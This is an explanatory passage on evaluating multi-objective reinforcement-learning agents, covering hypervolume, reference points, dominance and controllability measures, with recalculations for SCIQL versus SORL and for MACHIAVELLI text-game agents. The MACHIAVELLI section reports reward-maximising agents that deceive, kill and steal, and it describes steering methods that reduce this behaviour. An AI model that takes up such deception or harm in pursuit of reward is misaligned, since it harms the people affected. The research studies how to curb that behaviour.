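Expected utility doesn't need a reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes, but like any weighted sum, it can miss improvements to the front. Adding the stooping policy described earlier to sprinting and crawling produces a front that dominates the old one, yet expected utility stays the same because no weighted-sum user would choose to stoop. The formula also assumes that each user gets their best point on the front, which a controllable agent may fail to deliver. Distance to the ideal point counts only the nearest setting, so it suits a user who wants one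 balanced compromise rather than a range.

Sparsity is hard to interpret alone. Lower values are better, so M's 0.18 is better than N's 0.43, but an agent with two almost identical poor settings, (0.21, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.21), would score better than both, at 0.0002. De las Heras Molins and colleagues add that sparsity depends on the scales of the measures and can mislead when fronts have different numbers of points.

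The smallest shift is the only one of the four measures that can establish dominance, because it compares two fronts directly. A dominates B exactly when the shift from A to B is zero or negative and the shift from B to A is positive. The shifts between M and N are both positive (0.2 from M to N and 0.15 from N to M), so neither dominates. Zitzler and colleagues recommend this measure, or a version that multiplies the scores instead of adding to them, for general claims. It takes little computation and has a clear meaning, but it reflects only the worst gap, so one missing extreme setting can determine the score.

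Such disagreements also occur in real experiments. Röpke tested several methods on Minecart, a simulated task in which an agent collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel. IPRO, the method that builds a front by repeatedly setting minimum scores, achieved a hypervolume comparable to the other methods'. Two of its three versions did best on maximum utility loss, the most that any user in a large random sample would lose by having the agent's front instead of the estimated true one. But the same two versions did worse on the smallest shift needed to match that estimated front. They needed shifts of 0.54 and 0.66, while two methods designed for weighted sums each needed 0.42. Anyone choosing a method for Minecart would have to decide which of these two measures matters.

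### Matching the claim to the evidence

The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. The simplest test of dominance is to compare the two sets of results point by point. A claim about controllability needs a record of which setting produced which result. Hypervolume doesn't use this information, so it would be the same if an agent swapped its responses to the commands to run and crawl. All the claims in the table concern two particular fronts, and extending them to the training methods that produced those fronts requires repeated runs.

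| Claim about agents A and B | Evidence needed | Is a larger hypervolume for A enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A dominates B | Every result of B has a match in A, and some result of A has no match in B | No, it shows only that B does not dominate A |
| A can meet more demands on average | The share of demands each agent can meet, over a stated range and distribution | Yes, if demands are spread evenly over the box; otherwise the weighted version is needed |
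| A is better at a given limit | The best return of each agent among settings within the limit | No |
| A is more controllable than B | Results for each setting, showing whether a change of setting has the intended effect | No |

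## Two published comparisons, recalculated

Two recent papers publish enough averages to recalculate their hypervolumes from other reference points. One compares two methods for learning to move in a requested style, and the other is about steering agents away from unethical acts in text games. The areas below are newly calculated from these averages using the strip method.

### Style labels, and the score for ignoring them

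Petitbois and colleagues propose Style-Conditioned Implicit Q-Learning (SCIQL), whose agents learn only from recorded movement. There are three kinds of task: in Circle2d a point has to trace a target circle, in HalfCheetah a flat two-legged robot has to run forward without wasting effort, and in HumEnv the humanoid has to move fast. The recordings form seven datasets. In halfcheetah-fix, for example, the robot keeps to one way of running throughout each episode. The dataset halfcheetah-stitch contains the same episodes in shorter pieces, and in halfcheetah-vary the robot changes its way of running partway through.

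A criterion is one aspect of movement, such as speed or torso height, and has between two and eight labels. For the half-cheetah's torso, the labelling function splits heights from 0.4 to 0.8 into three equal bands, so a timestep with the torso at 0.5 gets the lowest label. There are 14 criteria and 52 labels. Adherence is again the percentage of timesteps with the requested label, and return is on a scale where 100 is ideal. The published figures are averages over all the labels of a criterion and over five seeds, with ten test episodes each.

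An agent that ignores the request still gets a fairly high adherence score. Its percentages for the labels of one criterion add up to 100, so it averages 33.3 on a criterion with three labels and 25 on one with four. HalfCheetah has three criteria with three labels and two with four, so the overall average is 30. Petitbois and colleagues also trained a plain imitation agent that never receives a label, and it scored exactly 30.0 on all three HalfCheetah datasets.

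### SORL's temperature and SCIQL's gate

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed the rival method, SORL, for a different purpose in *Stylized Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The original version sorts recorded episodes into clusters of similar behaviour and trains one policy per cluster, without anyone requesting a style. It then raises each policy's return while keeping the policy close to its cluster. Mao and colleagues tested SORL on a small shooting game, six Atari games and an online basketball game, where the three policies came to prefer different shooting distances. They judged the policies on return, variety, and how well their actions matched the recordings.

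Petitbois and colleagues replaced the clusters with their own style labels, so their results concern this adapted version. It copies each recorded action with the weight

p(z | s, a) × exp(β × A_task).

Here p(z | s, a) is the estimated probability that action a in state s belongs to style z, and A_task is the action's advantage on the task. SORL's temperature, β, sets how much the task matters. With β at 0, the agent imitates the requested style and ignores return.

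Suppose one recorded action belongs to the style with probability 0.9 and has a task advantage of 0, while another belongs with probability 0.1 and has a task advantage of 1. The first action has a weight of 0.9 at every temperature β. The second has a weight of 0.1 if β is 0, about 0.27 if β is 1 and about 2 if β is 3. When β is 3, the agent therefore mostly copies the second action, which probably doesn't fit the style.

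SCIQL also estimates a style advantage, A_style, which is how much an action improves the agent's chances of showing the requested style later. This matters because an agent often has to pass through other styles first. A humanoid that is lying down has to stand up and accelerate before it can run fast, and none of those early steps has the label "fast". During training, the program pairs recorded actions with random style labels, so the agent practises reaching a style from states where the recordings never show it.

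SCIQL then combines the two advantages by gated advantage weighting:

ξ = A_style + σ(A_style) × A_task, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The gate function σ is close to 1 for actions that help the style a lot and close to 0 for actions that harm it a lot. The agent copies recorded actions with a weight that grows exponentially with ξ.

An action with a task advantage of 1 and a style advantage of 2 has a gate of 0.88 and a ξ of 2.88. With the same task advantage but a style advantage of −2, the gate is 0.12 and ξ is −1.88. A plain sum would count the full task advantage in both cases. But the gate is always above 0, so a very large task advantage can still outweigh a loss of style.

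The comparison includes three variants of each method. SORL's variants use temperatures of 0, 1 and 3. SCIQL's style-only variant disregards return, its style-first variant uses the formula above, and its task-first variant puts return ahead of style. The researchers trained all six separately, with 565 training runs for each. Training fixes the balance between style and return, so a user can't adjust it at run time, though they can request a different label.

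The comparison is even in the number of points, with three per method, but less so in computing time. On the two simpler tasks, a SCIQL run took about 35 minutes and a SORL run about 15 on the same type of processor.

### Where the 41 and 163 per cent come from

Petitbois and colleagues report that SCIQL leads by 41 to 163 per cent in hypervolume, and they state in the caption to their plots that it "dominates the Pareto frontier". They don't give the reference point for the hypervolume, but setting it to a return of 0 and an adherence of 0 reproduces both ends of the range.

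| Dataset | SORL | SCIQL | SCIQL's lead (%) | Does SCIQL's front dominate SORL's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle2d-inplace | 4,082 | 5,914 | 45 | no |
| circle2d-navigate | 4,252 | 6,283 | 48 | no |
| halfcheetah-fix | 3,834 | 5,412 | 41 | no |
| halfcheetah-stitch | 3,621 | 5,416 | 50 | no |
| halfcheetah-vary | 3,383 | 5,680 | 68 | yes |
| humenv-simple | 1,988 | 3,635 | 83 | yes |
| humenv-complex | 868 | 2,280 | 163 | yes |

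SCIQL has the larger hypervolume on all seven datasets, as claimed. The dominance claim, if it means that SCIQL's front dominates SORL's, holds on three of them. On the other four, SORL has at least one variant that no SCIQL variant matches on both measures, which is compatible with SCIQL's larger hypervolumes.

On the Circle2d datasets, the exceptions fall in a gap between SCIQL's variants. On circle2d-inplace, for instance, SORL at a temperature of 3 has an adherence of 53.9 and a return of 73.6. SCIQL's style-first variant has higher adherence but a return of 68.6, and its task-first variant has a higher return but an adherence of 47.9. A fourth SCIQL variant between those two might well have dominated SORL's point. On halfcheetah-fix and halfcheetah-stitch, the exceptions include the highest return of any variant, so adding a variant between SCIQL's existing ones would not remove them.

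The paper's third claim is that the style-first variant is 18 to 28 per cent closer than SORL to the ideal point of 100 on both measures. The published averages support this reasonably well, giving 15 to 28 per cent when the comparison is with SORL's closest variant on each dataset. This calculation doesn't need a hypervolume reference point.

### One dataset from four reference points

These are the averages for halfcheetah-fix, over all five criteria.

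| Variant | Adherence | Return |
|---|---|---|
| SORL, temperature 0 | 53.1 | 32.1 |
| SORL, temperature 1 | 44.4 | 72.8 |
| SORL, temperature 3 | 41.3 | 80.6 |
| SCIQL, style only | 78.0 | 47.6 |
| SCIQL, style first | 78.1 | 56.5 |
| SCIQL, task first | 49.7 | 76.6 |

SORL at a temperature of 3 is undominated, because every SCIQL variant has a lower return. SCIQL's style-only variant adds nothing to the front, since the style-first variant is slightly better on adherence and much better on return. With reference points written as (adherence, return), the areas are:

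| Reference point | SORL | SCIQL | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3,834 | 5,412 | SCIQL by 41% |
| (30, 0) | 1,416 | 3,114 | SCIQL by 120% |
| (30, 30) | 723 | 1,671 | SCIQL by 131% |
| (0, 70) | 446 | 328 | SORL by 36% |

The second row arguably uses the most natural starting point, because 30 is the adherence of an agent that ignores the request. Measured from 30, SCIQL's lead is about three times the published figure. Starting from zero therefore made the published result look weaker here, which is some evidence that Petitbois and colleagues didn't choose zero to flatter their method.

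The last row suits a user who needs a return of at least 70 and would accept any style. Only three variants meet this requirement, and two of them are SORL's. The requirement is narrow, but someone who wants a fast robot with some style might have it.

If demands are spread evenly, the areas from (0, 0) imply that both methods can meet about 37 per cent of them. SCIQL alone can meet another 17 per cent, SORL alone can meet 2 per cent, and neither can meet the rest. The smallest shifts also favour SCIQL, which would need 4 more on both measures to match everything SORL offers, whereas SORL would need 25 more on both to match everything SCIQL offers.

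For a user with a fixed minimum adherence, the best available return on halfcheetah-fix is:

| Minimum adherence | SORL | SCIQL |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80.6 | 76.6 |
| 44 | 72.8 | 76.6 |
| 50 | 32.1 | 56.5 |
| 60 | none | 56.5 |

SORL's temperature can take any value, and the three settings may miss good compromises between 0 and 1, where return more than doubles while adherence drops by 8.7. If in-between temperatures gave in-between results, though, even a perfect set of them would add only 378 to SORL's area, by filling the two notches in its staircase. The total would be 4,212, and SCIQL's area would still be 28 per cent larger.

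### Variants that hardly follow the style

On halfcheetah-stitch, SORL at a temperature of 1 has an adherence of 41.1 and a return of 81.3. SCIQL's task-first variant is lower on both averages, at 33.8 and 80.4. The differences are within the spread the paper reports, which is about 5 and 6 for the two adherence scores and 3 and 9 for the two returns. They are weak evidence that SORL is better at this end of the front and give no support for SCIQL being better there.

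An adherence of 33.8 is also barely above the 30 that an agent gets for ignoring the request. The same thing happens on humenv-complex, the dataset with the 163 per cent lead. Both of its criteria have three labels, so an agent that ignores the request scores 33.3 for adherence, and SCIQL's task-first variant scores the same. That variant has by far the highest return in the comparison (41.0), and the rectangle under it makes up 60 per cent of SCIQL's area. SORL's variants at temperatures of 1 and 3 score 25.4 and 23.5 for adherence, which is worse than an agent that ignores the request.

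With the reference point at an adherence of 33.3 and a return of 0, these variants no longer contribute to the area. SCIQL's area is then 914 and SORL's is 73. SCIQL's lead was 163 per cent, and its area is now more than twelve times SORL's, although the six variants are the same. When one area is close to zero, the ratio is a poor measure of how much better the other method is. The scores give a clearer comparison. SCIQL's style-first variant has an adherence of 90.8 and a return of 15.9, while SORL's best variant for following the style has an adherence of 47.7 and a return of 5.1.

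### What the average over criteria hides

Each dataset's figures are averages over up to six criteria, but a user asks for only one at a time. Splitting the seven datasets by criterion gives 30 comparisons, and SORL has the larger hypervolume in five of them.

| Dataset and criterion | SORL | SCIQL |
|---|---|---|
| circle2d-inplace, turn direction | 8,873 | 8,032 |
| circle2d-inplace, speed | 8,987 | 8,797 |
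| circle2d-inplace, curvature noise | 3,634 | 3,598 |
| circle2d-navigate, radius | 8,294 | 8,169 |
| halfcheetah-fix, torso height | 6,624 | 6,151 |

Three of these leads are about 2 per cent or less, too small to mean much, but the lead on turn direction is 10 per cent. When the point is meant to circle clockwise, SORL at a temperature of 3 has an adherence of 97.9 and a return of 90.1. SCIQL's style-first variant has about the same return but an adherence of 85.5.

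Petitbois and colleagues attribute SCIQL's worse result on turn direction to training on random labels. An agent can turn left or right from anywhere, so it doesn't need to learn how to reach the style from elsewhere, and random labels only make the problem harder. When they used each recorded action's actual label instead, SCIQL's adherence rose to the maximum. A user who knew this in advance could do the same for simple criteria. The published comparison uses random labels throughout, which is the fairer test of a method with one standard recipe.

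On the same dataset, SCIQL's overall lead of 45 per cent comes largely from two other criteria, position and movement direction. For position, the user asks the point to stay in one of eight areas. SORL's best adherence is 15.5, little better than the 12.5 an agent would score by ignoring the request, while SCIQL reaches 98.0. For movement direction, SCIQL's hypervolume is 1,337 and SORL's is 3. The 45 per cent doesn't describe any single user's experience, because SORL is somewhat better for a user who cares about one criterion and useless for a user who cares about another.

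Averaging first and computing the hypervolume afterwards also creates points that aren't on any real front. On circle2d-inplace, the style-first variant averages 71.6 for adherence and 68.6 for return, but it has 96.1 and 17.3 on position, and 14.5 and 80.8 on movement direction. Computing a hypervolume for each criterion and then reporting the distribution would have been more informative.

### SCIQL's advantage at high adherence

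SCIQL's advantage for users who care about style doesn't depend on the choice of reference point. On every dataset, its style-first variant beats SORL's most adherent variant on both average adherence and average return. The difference in adherence is between 12 and 43 on six datasets and negligible on humenv-simple, where both methods score above 99. The difference in return ranges from 11 to 52. The pattern mostly holds for individual criteria. A SCIQL variant has the highest adherence in all 18 comparisons on HalfCheetah and HumEnv, but not on a few of the simpler criteria in Circle2d.

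It is less clear how much of this lead comes from the gate. SCIQL's style-only variant has no gate, and on halfcheetah-fix it already has an adherence of 78.0, against 53.1 for SORL at a temperature of 0. Petitbois and colleagues attribute this part of the lead to learning style values and training on random labels. The gate has to be judged by how return and adherence change when the task is added. On halfcheetah-fix, return rises from 47.6 to 56.5 with no loss of adherence. On circle2d-inplace, return rises from 6.6 to 68.6 and adherence falls by 3. The gate does not preserve the style on halfcheetah-stitch, where return rises by 23 but adherence falls by 17.

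The hypervolume comparison between SCIQL and SORL can't isolate the gate's effect, because the two methods differ in both their style learning and their trade-off rule. A test of the gate alone would compare it with a plain sum of the two advantages inside SCIQL. The paper argues against the plain sum, but its three ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) concern how the program estimates and samples style labels and how it handles wrong ones.

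### Steering a trained agent in text games

The second comparison uses a method with an adjustable parameter. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) sought to make a trained agent behave more ethically without retraining it. They used ten of the MACHIAVELLI games, in which the player reads a scene, picks one of several actions and collects points for progress. Annotations record whether each action involves deception, killing, stealing or some other violation. For each game, they trained a base agent to maximise points.

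They then trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation, on games outside the test set. A classifier reads a scene and a possible action and estimates whether the action is a violation of its kind. The program turns these estimates into probabilities that favour the innocent actions, and blends them with the base agent's own probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_base(a) + α × P_classifier(a).

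This is policy interpolation, and α is the trade-off setting. When α is 0, the action probabilities come only from the base agent, and when it is 1, they come only from the classifier. Suppose the base agent would lie to a guard with probability 0.7, bargain with 0.2 and leave with 0.1, while the classifier for deception assigns these actions 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. With α at 0.5, the combined probabilities are 0.4, 0.325 and 0.275, so the agent lies less often, but lying is still its most likely choice.

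The blend applies at every choice, unlike the random mixing of whole episodes described earlier, so its results needn't lie on the straight line between the two extremes. They are somewhat better than that line.

When α is 1, the formula doesn't include points. If the classifier rates all the actions equally harmless, the agent picks one at random.

The classifiers detect about 90 per cent of violations on average, but violations are rare and many of the actions they flag are harmless. These false alarms may lower the agent's score, but Mujtaba and colleagues accept them because they consider a missed violation worse.

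The alternative is an agent with an artificial conscience, a method from the benchmark's creators. During training, the program subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of any action that a classifier classifies as harmful. This produces one policy per game, with no setting for the user to adjust.

### One trained agent against seven settings

Points are a percentage of those available in a game. Violations are relative to an agent that acts at random, whose average over 1,000 playthroughs counts as 100, so lower is better. Mujtaba and colleagues report these averages over the ten games:

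| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent (α = 0) | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 |
| Steered, α = 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Steered, α = 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 |
| Steered, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Trained conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| Random | 11.98 | 100.00 |

They emphasise, correctly, that half steering removes 62 violations on this scale and that steering ends up with fewer violations than the trained conscience. But with half steering the difference from the trained conscience is only 5.6 violations, and half steering earns 12 points fewer than that agent's 27.65. Full steering earns about as many points as acting at random.

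To compute a hypervolume, let adherence be the reference number of violations minus the agent's violations. With the reference point at 0 points and 170 violations, the base agent has an adherence of 7.95, half steering has 69.9, full steering has 75.3 and the trained conscience has 64.3. The areas are:

- base agent with half and full steering: 7.95 × 29.67 + 61.95 × 15.6 + 5.4 × 11.9 = 1,267
- trained conscience: 64.3 × 27.65 = 1,778

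A single policy with no adjustable setting has a hypervolume 40 per cent larger than three settings of an adjustable agent combined, and 20 per cent larger than all seven combined. This result depends heavily on the reference point.

| Reference point (points, violations) | Steered, three settings | Steered, seven settings | Trained conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 170) | 1,267 | 1,479 | 1,778 |
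| (11.98, 170) | 365 | 577 | 1,008 |
| (0, 120) | 375 | 436 | 395 |
| (0, 105) | 141 | 150 | 0 |

In the second row, the area is measured from the random agent's points, so the steered agents no longer get credit for playing no better than chance. The trained conscience's area is then nearly three times that of the three settings. In the last row its area is zero because its 105.70 violations exceed the reference, though by less than 1 per cent.

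In the third row, the ranking depends on the number of settings. The trained conscience ranks above the steered agent when that agent is run at three settings and below it when it is run at seven, although the steered agent is the same in both columns.

The trained conscience dominates the steering setting at 0.2, with slightly fewer violations and many more points. It doesn't dominate the whole family, because the base agent has more points and the settings from 0.4 upwards have fewer violations. The trained conscience is the better choice for a user who can tolerate 106 violations, but one who insists on 102 or fewer has to use steering.

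The seven settings also include none between α = 0 and α = 0.2, where most of the effect of steering occurs: points drop from 29.67 to 19.2 and violations from 162.05 to 106.0. This leaves a notch in the front with an area of 587. A single extra setting with 26.7 points and 122 violations would fill about half of it and give the steered family the larger hypervolume from the reference point (0, 170), even though the trained conscience dominates that setting too. It is unknown whether α = 0.1 would do this well. The trained conscience's 20 per cent lead is therefore less secure than SCIQL's lead over SORL, which would hold even with the best possible choice of in-between temperatures.

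Mujtaba and colleagues also combined the two methods by steering the agent that already had a trained conscience. The unsteered agent and four steered settings together cover a hypervolume of 1,918 from the reference point (0, 170), more than either method alone. Most of this comes from the unsteered agent. Raising α from 0 to 0.2 lowers the score by 9 points and removes fewer than 2 violations.

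### Totals from agents with different targets

Each steered agent tries to avoid one kind of violation, such as deception or killing. For the steered agents' totals, Mujtaba and colleagues counted all the violations each agent committed and averaged the counts across agents. The totals therefore include thefts by an agent steered only away from deception. But the row for each single kind of violation comes only from the agent steered away from that kind.

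| Violation | Base | Half steering | Full steering | Trained conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 101 | 50 | 102 |
| Intending harm | 172 | 75 | 47 | 114 |
| Non-physical harm | 185 | 89 | 59 | 124 |
| Deception | 142 | 79 | 65 | 98 |
| All violations | 162 | 100 | 95 | 106 |

Full steering cuts the intention to harm by nearly three quarters, but the total by only about 40 per cent. Even an agent that used the true annotations to avoid one kind of violation had a total of 82, so the smaller cut in the total is partly a result of targeting only one kind.

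The hypervolume ranking can also change. For intending harm, with a reference point of 0 game points and 170 violations, half and full steering cover about 1,813 and the trained conscience covers 1,554. The base agent falls outside the reference point. The calculation uses the steered agents' average points, which vary little between targets. A user who mainly wants an agent that doesn't plan to hurt anybody might reasonably prefer the steered one if its low game score is acceptable.

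Neither comparison is quite fair. The total counts all ten kinds of violation, which favours the trained conscience over agents steered away from only some of them. The single rows favour the steered agents because each row counts only the kind of violation that the agent was steered away from. The formula can average several classifiers, so an agent steered away from all ten kinds at once would be a better match for the trained conscience, but Mujtaba and colleagues combined at most two targets.

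The averages also hide differences between games. The base agent's trespassing score averages 197 over the ten games, with a standard deviation of 325. Since scores can't be negative, at least one game must have a score above 500. Violations in each game are measured relative to those of a random player, so a few incidents can produce a very high score in a game where random play rarely leads to trespassing. A front for each game would show whether the trained conscience does better in most games or only in a few with extreme scores.

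## Checking that the agent follows its setting

Suppose a single controllable humanoid produces the five invented policies from the first section. Its setting is the weight on adherence, with the remaining weight on return. Now suppose a programmer connects the input backwards.

| Weight on adherence | Return | Adherence (%) | Return, input reversed | Adherence, input reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
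| 0 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 95 | 90 | 10 |

The hypervolume from (0, 0) is 5,300 both times, and sparsity, distance to the ideal point and the smallest shift also stay the same. But a user who puts all the weight on crawling now gets a sprint. Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *PROMO* for a four-legged robot, whose policy may cover a broad front and still be unreliable to operate.

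### Agents that ignore their weights

In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether the usual measures can identify a controllable agent. They compared MOPPO, which takes the weights as input, with two agents that can't respond to a user. One was ordinary PPO, trained on a single reward. The other was trained like MOPPO, but its network never received the weights.

All three learned to play three games, each with three objectives. In MOBA, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and the objectives are gaining experience, destroying towers and staying alive. In Snake, many snakes compete to eat food and the remains of other snakes without crashing. In Tetris, the agent earns reward for dropping pieces quickly, rotating them and clearing several lines at once.

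De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained each method in each game with 30 seeds and kept the best run, weighting success at the game and return equally. They then tested MOPPO at 30 evenly spaced weightings and ran each of the other agents 30 times. For the hypervolume, they scaled every objective from 0 to 1 across the three methods and put the reference point 0.1 beyond the nadir point.

| Game | PPO | MOPPO without weights | MOPPO |
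|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.330 | 0.345 | 0.365 |
| Snake | 1.168 | 0.310 | 1.021 |
| Tetris | 0.127 | 0.118 | 0.428 |

MOPPO, the only controllable agent, had the largest hypervolume in one of the three games. In all three, it scored worse than the other agents on sparsity because its results were more spread out.

PPO's hypervolume in MOBA is close to 1.1³ = 1.331, the maximum possible with these scales and this reference point. It is so close that at least one of PPO's results must fall short of the best score by no more than a tenth of the range on all three objectives at once. An agent that good doesn't need a variety of results to get a high hypervolume. With two measures, for instance, a single result of (0.8, 0.8) has a hypervolume of 0.64 from (0, 0), while a steerable agent with results of (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) has only 0.48.

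Ranking PPO above MOPPO by hypervolume is reasonable here, because most users of the MOBA agent would probably be better off with PPO, whose expected utility was 2.31 against 1.69 for MOPPO. But a larger hypervolume is not evidence that an agent adapts to its user.

### Rank correlation

Controllability is how reliably a change of setting produces the intended change in behaviour. De las Heras Molins and colleagues break it down into two properties. Results should depend on the weights in a predictable way, and different weights should give measurably different results. They measure it with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the weights on one objective with the order of the returns on that objective. For n settings without ties,

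ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a setting's rank by weight and its rank by result. A value of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that the result has no overall tendency to rise or fall with the weight.

Suppose the humanoid produces its five results in a scrambled order:

| Weight on adherence | Rank by weight | Adherence (%) | Rank by adherence | d² |
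|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 95 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 80 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With the original order ρ is 1, and with the reversed input it is −1. The hypervolume is 5,300 in all three cases.

Kendall's rank correlation is an alternative that counts pairs. Here eight of the ten pairs of settings are in the right order and two in the wrong order, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend Kendall's version if the only assumption is that results rise with the weight. They prefer Spearman's if results should also rise roughly in proportion, because Spearman's accounts for how far out of place a result is.

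These are the values of ρ for MOPPO in the three games:

| Game | Objective and rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MOBA | experience 0.737, staying alive 0.520, towers 0.056 |
| Snake | avoiding crashes 0.959, food −0.160, remains −0.655 |
| Tetris | combos 0.874, dropping 0.733, rotating 0.695 |

In Tetris, a user can steer all three objectives. In MOBA, the weight on towers made almost no difference. In Snake, the agent tended to eat fewer remains when the user asked for more. The weak correlation for food could be due to chance, but the correlation for remains is too strong to be explained that way.

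De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the reward design in Snake is at fault. The reward is −1 for a crash, 0.1 for a piece of food and 0.01 for a piece of another snake's remains. With a weight of 0.8 on remains and 0.1 on each of the others, a piece of remains is still worth less than a piece of food (0.008 against 0.01), and a crash gives −0.1. The amount a snake eats may therefore depend mostly on how long it survives, and putting more weight on remains leaves less for survival.

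### Expected utility and cosine similarity

Expected utility does use the weights, but its usual formula gives each user the best result on the front. If five users of the humanoid, one for each setting in the first table, could pick freely from the five results, their average utility would be 79.25 whether the input is connected correctly or in reverse. At their own settings, they get an average of 75 with the correct input and 38 with the reversed one.

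Some papers calculate the delivered figure instead, and also call it expected utility. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated humanoids. It scores the agent's result at each of 50 weightings using that same weighting, then averages the scores. A paper therefore needs to state which version it uses. The gap between the two versions measures what users lose because the agent doesn't give them the best result it can produce.

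Cosine similarity measures the angle between the list of weights and the list of returns. It is 1 if they are in the same proportions and 0 if they are at right angles. *PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) uses it during training to keep an objective with large numbers from dominating the choice of action. In the paper's example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and two actions have estimated values of (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 10). The second action has the higher weighted sum, 1.09 to 0.91, although the user cares mostly about the first objective. Multiplying each sum by its cosine similarity gives about 0.68 for the first action and 0.13 for the second, so the agent picks the first.

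As a test of controllability, cosine similarity has several blind spots:

- It ignores quality. With equal weights, results of (10, 10) and (90, 90) both score 1.
- It doesn't show which way the agent erred. With equal weights, (80, 40) and (40, 80) both score 0.95.
- It can be high for an agent that ignores its input. An agent that always returned (50, 50) would average 0.84 over the humanoid's five settings.

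A check on cosine similarity would catch the reversed input, where the average drops from 0.98 to 0.57. But in the three games, the agents that ignored their weights scored between 0.65 and 0.79, and in Snake PPO tied with MOPPO. Basaklar and colleagues add that not every front lines up with the weights, so even an agent that gives every user the best available result can have a low cosine similarity.

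### Large hypervolume, poor ordering

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, found a clear conflict between hypervolume and controllability. Their benchmark has 19 problems in which an agent allocates a city's resources to competing demands. They measure controllability with an ordering score. They raise each objective's weight from 0 to 1 in steps, with random weights on the others, and calculate Spearman's ρ between the weight and the result. They then rescale ρ to (ρ + 1)/2 and average over repetitions and objectives. An agent whose results are unrelated to its weights therefore scores about 0.5, which is easy to mistake for moderate success.

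On the three largest problems, with 100 demands, 100 resources and five objectives, they compared an ordinary neural network with one designed for graphs. The averages over five seeds were:

| Problem | Hypervolume, ordinary (millions) | Hypervolume, graph (millions) | Ordering score, ordinary | Ordering score, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | 3.6 | 14.2 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 6b | 4.2 | 14.6 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
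| 6c | 7.9 | 33.7 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

On problem 6c, the graph network had more than four times the hypervolume, but its ordering score of 0.54 corresponds to an average ρ of only 0.08. A user who increased the weight on one objective could hardly predict whether that objective would improve.

Jiang and colleagues also report the share of tested weightings that give a non-dominated result. On these three problems, that share never exceeded a fifth for either network, so most users would have done better with a setting other than their own. Hypervolume doesn't show this because dominated results don't affect it.

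### Preference coverage collapse

An agent can also respond to its setting over only part of the range. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines the extreme case, mode collapse, as a region of weights in which two different weightings lead to indistinguishable action probabilities in every state. The paper's training method penalises the agent unless its actions differ in proportion to the difference in weights. This ensures that actions vary with the weights, but not necessarily in the right direction, so a humanoid with its input reversed would still avoid the penalty.

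In September 2026, *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* traced a related failure to hindsight relabelling, a popular training shortcut. Many programs store past steps with the weights used at the time. Hindsight relabelling replaces those weights with the trade-off the agent actually achieved, so a failed attempt becomes an example of success at something else. Suppose a hopping robot has to balance speed against energy use and falls within a few dozen steps. Relabelling treats the trade-off it reached before falling as the one the user wanted. After many such falls, the agent has trained mostly on the narrow range of trade-offs it happened to reach.

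The researchers tested four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, usually with 16 seeds for each of the 36 combinations. Relabelling reduced delivered expected utility in 19 combinations, by up to four standard deviations, raised it in one, and made no clear difference in the other 16. In one hopping task, relabelling half of the stored steps did not lower utility, but relabelling all of them lowered it by 3.5 standard deviations.

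They used two measures of coverage. Effective coverage is

C = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of weightings for which result k is the best on the front. If two results each serve half of the weightings, C is 2; if one serves 90 per cent, C is about 1.4. Abandoned preference mass is the share of weightings at which utility falls below 90 per cent of what the same algorithm achieves without relabelling.

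Abandoned preference mass followed the harm much more closely. Its rank correlation with the change in utility was −0.73, compared with 0.40 for effective coverage. In one hopping task, the relabelled agent kept a varied front but did worse everywhere, so it had abandoned 100 per cent of the weightings while its effective coverage looked healthy. In the harmed combinations, the abandoned share averaged 69 per cent. It fell to 6 per cent when the program stored a blend of three parts requested weights to one part achieved, and 16 of the 19 combinations recovered. (One that relabelling hadn't affected got worse.)

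Both measures are computed from the finished front, so neither would detect an agent whose settings are in the wrong order. They show whether a good result exists for each user, but rank correlation is still needed to check whether the setting leads to that result.

### Where rank correlation misleads

Rank correlation does not measure the quality of an agent's results. In the humour and helpfulness test by He and colleagues, MOC and Rewarded Soups both had a Kendall correlation of 1.00, although MOC's hypervolume was more than twice as large. RiC had a larger hypervolume than Rewarded Soups, but a correlation of only 0.78. Rank correlation also does not measure how much adherence changes between settings. An agent whose adherence rose steadily from 50.0 to 50.4 per cent over five settings would score 1, even though its user would not notice the change.

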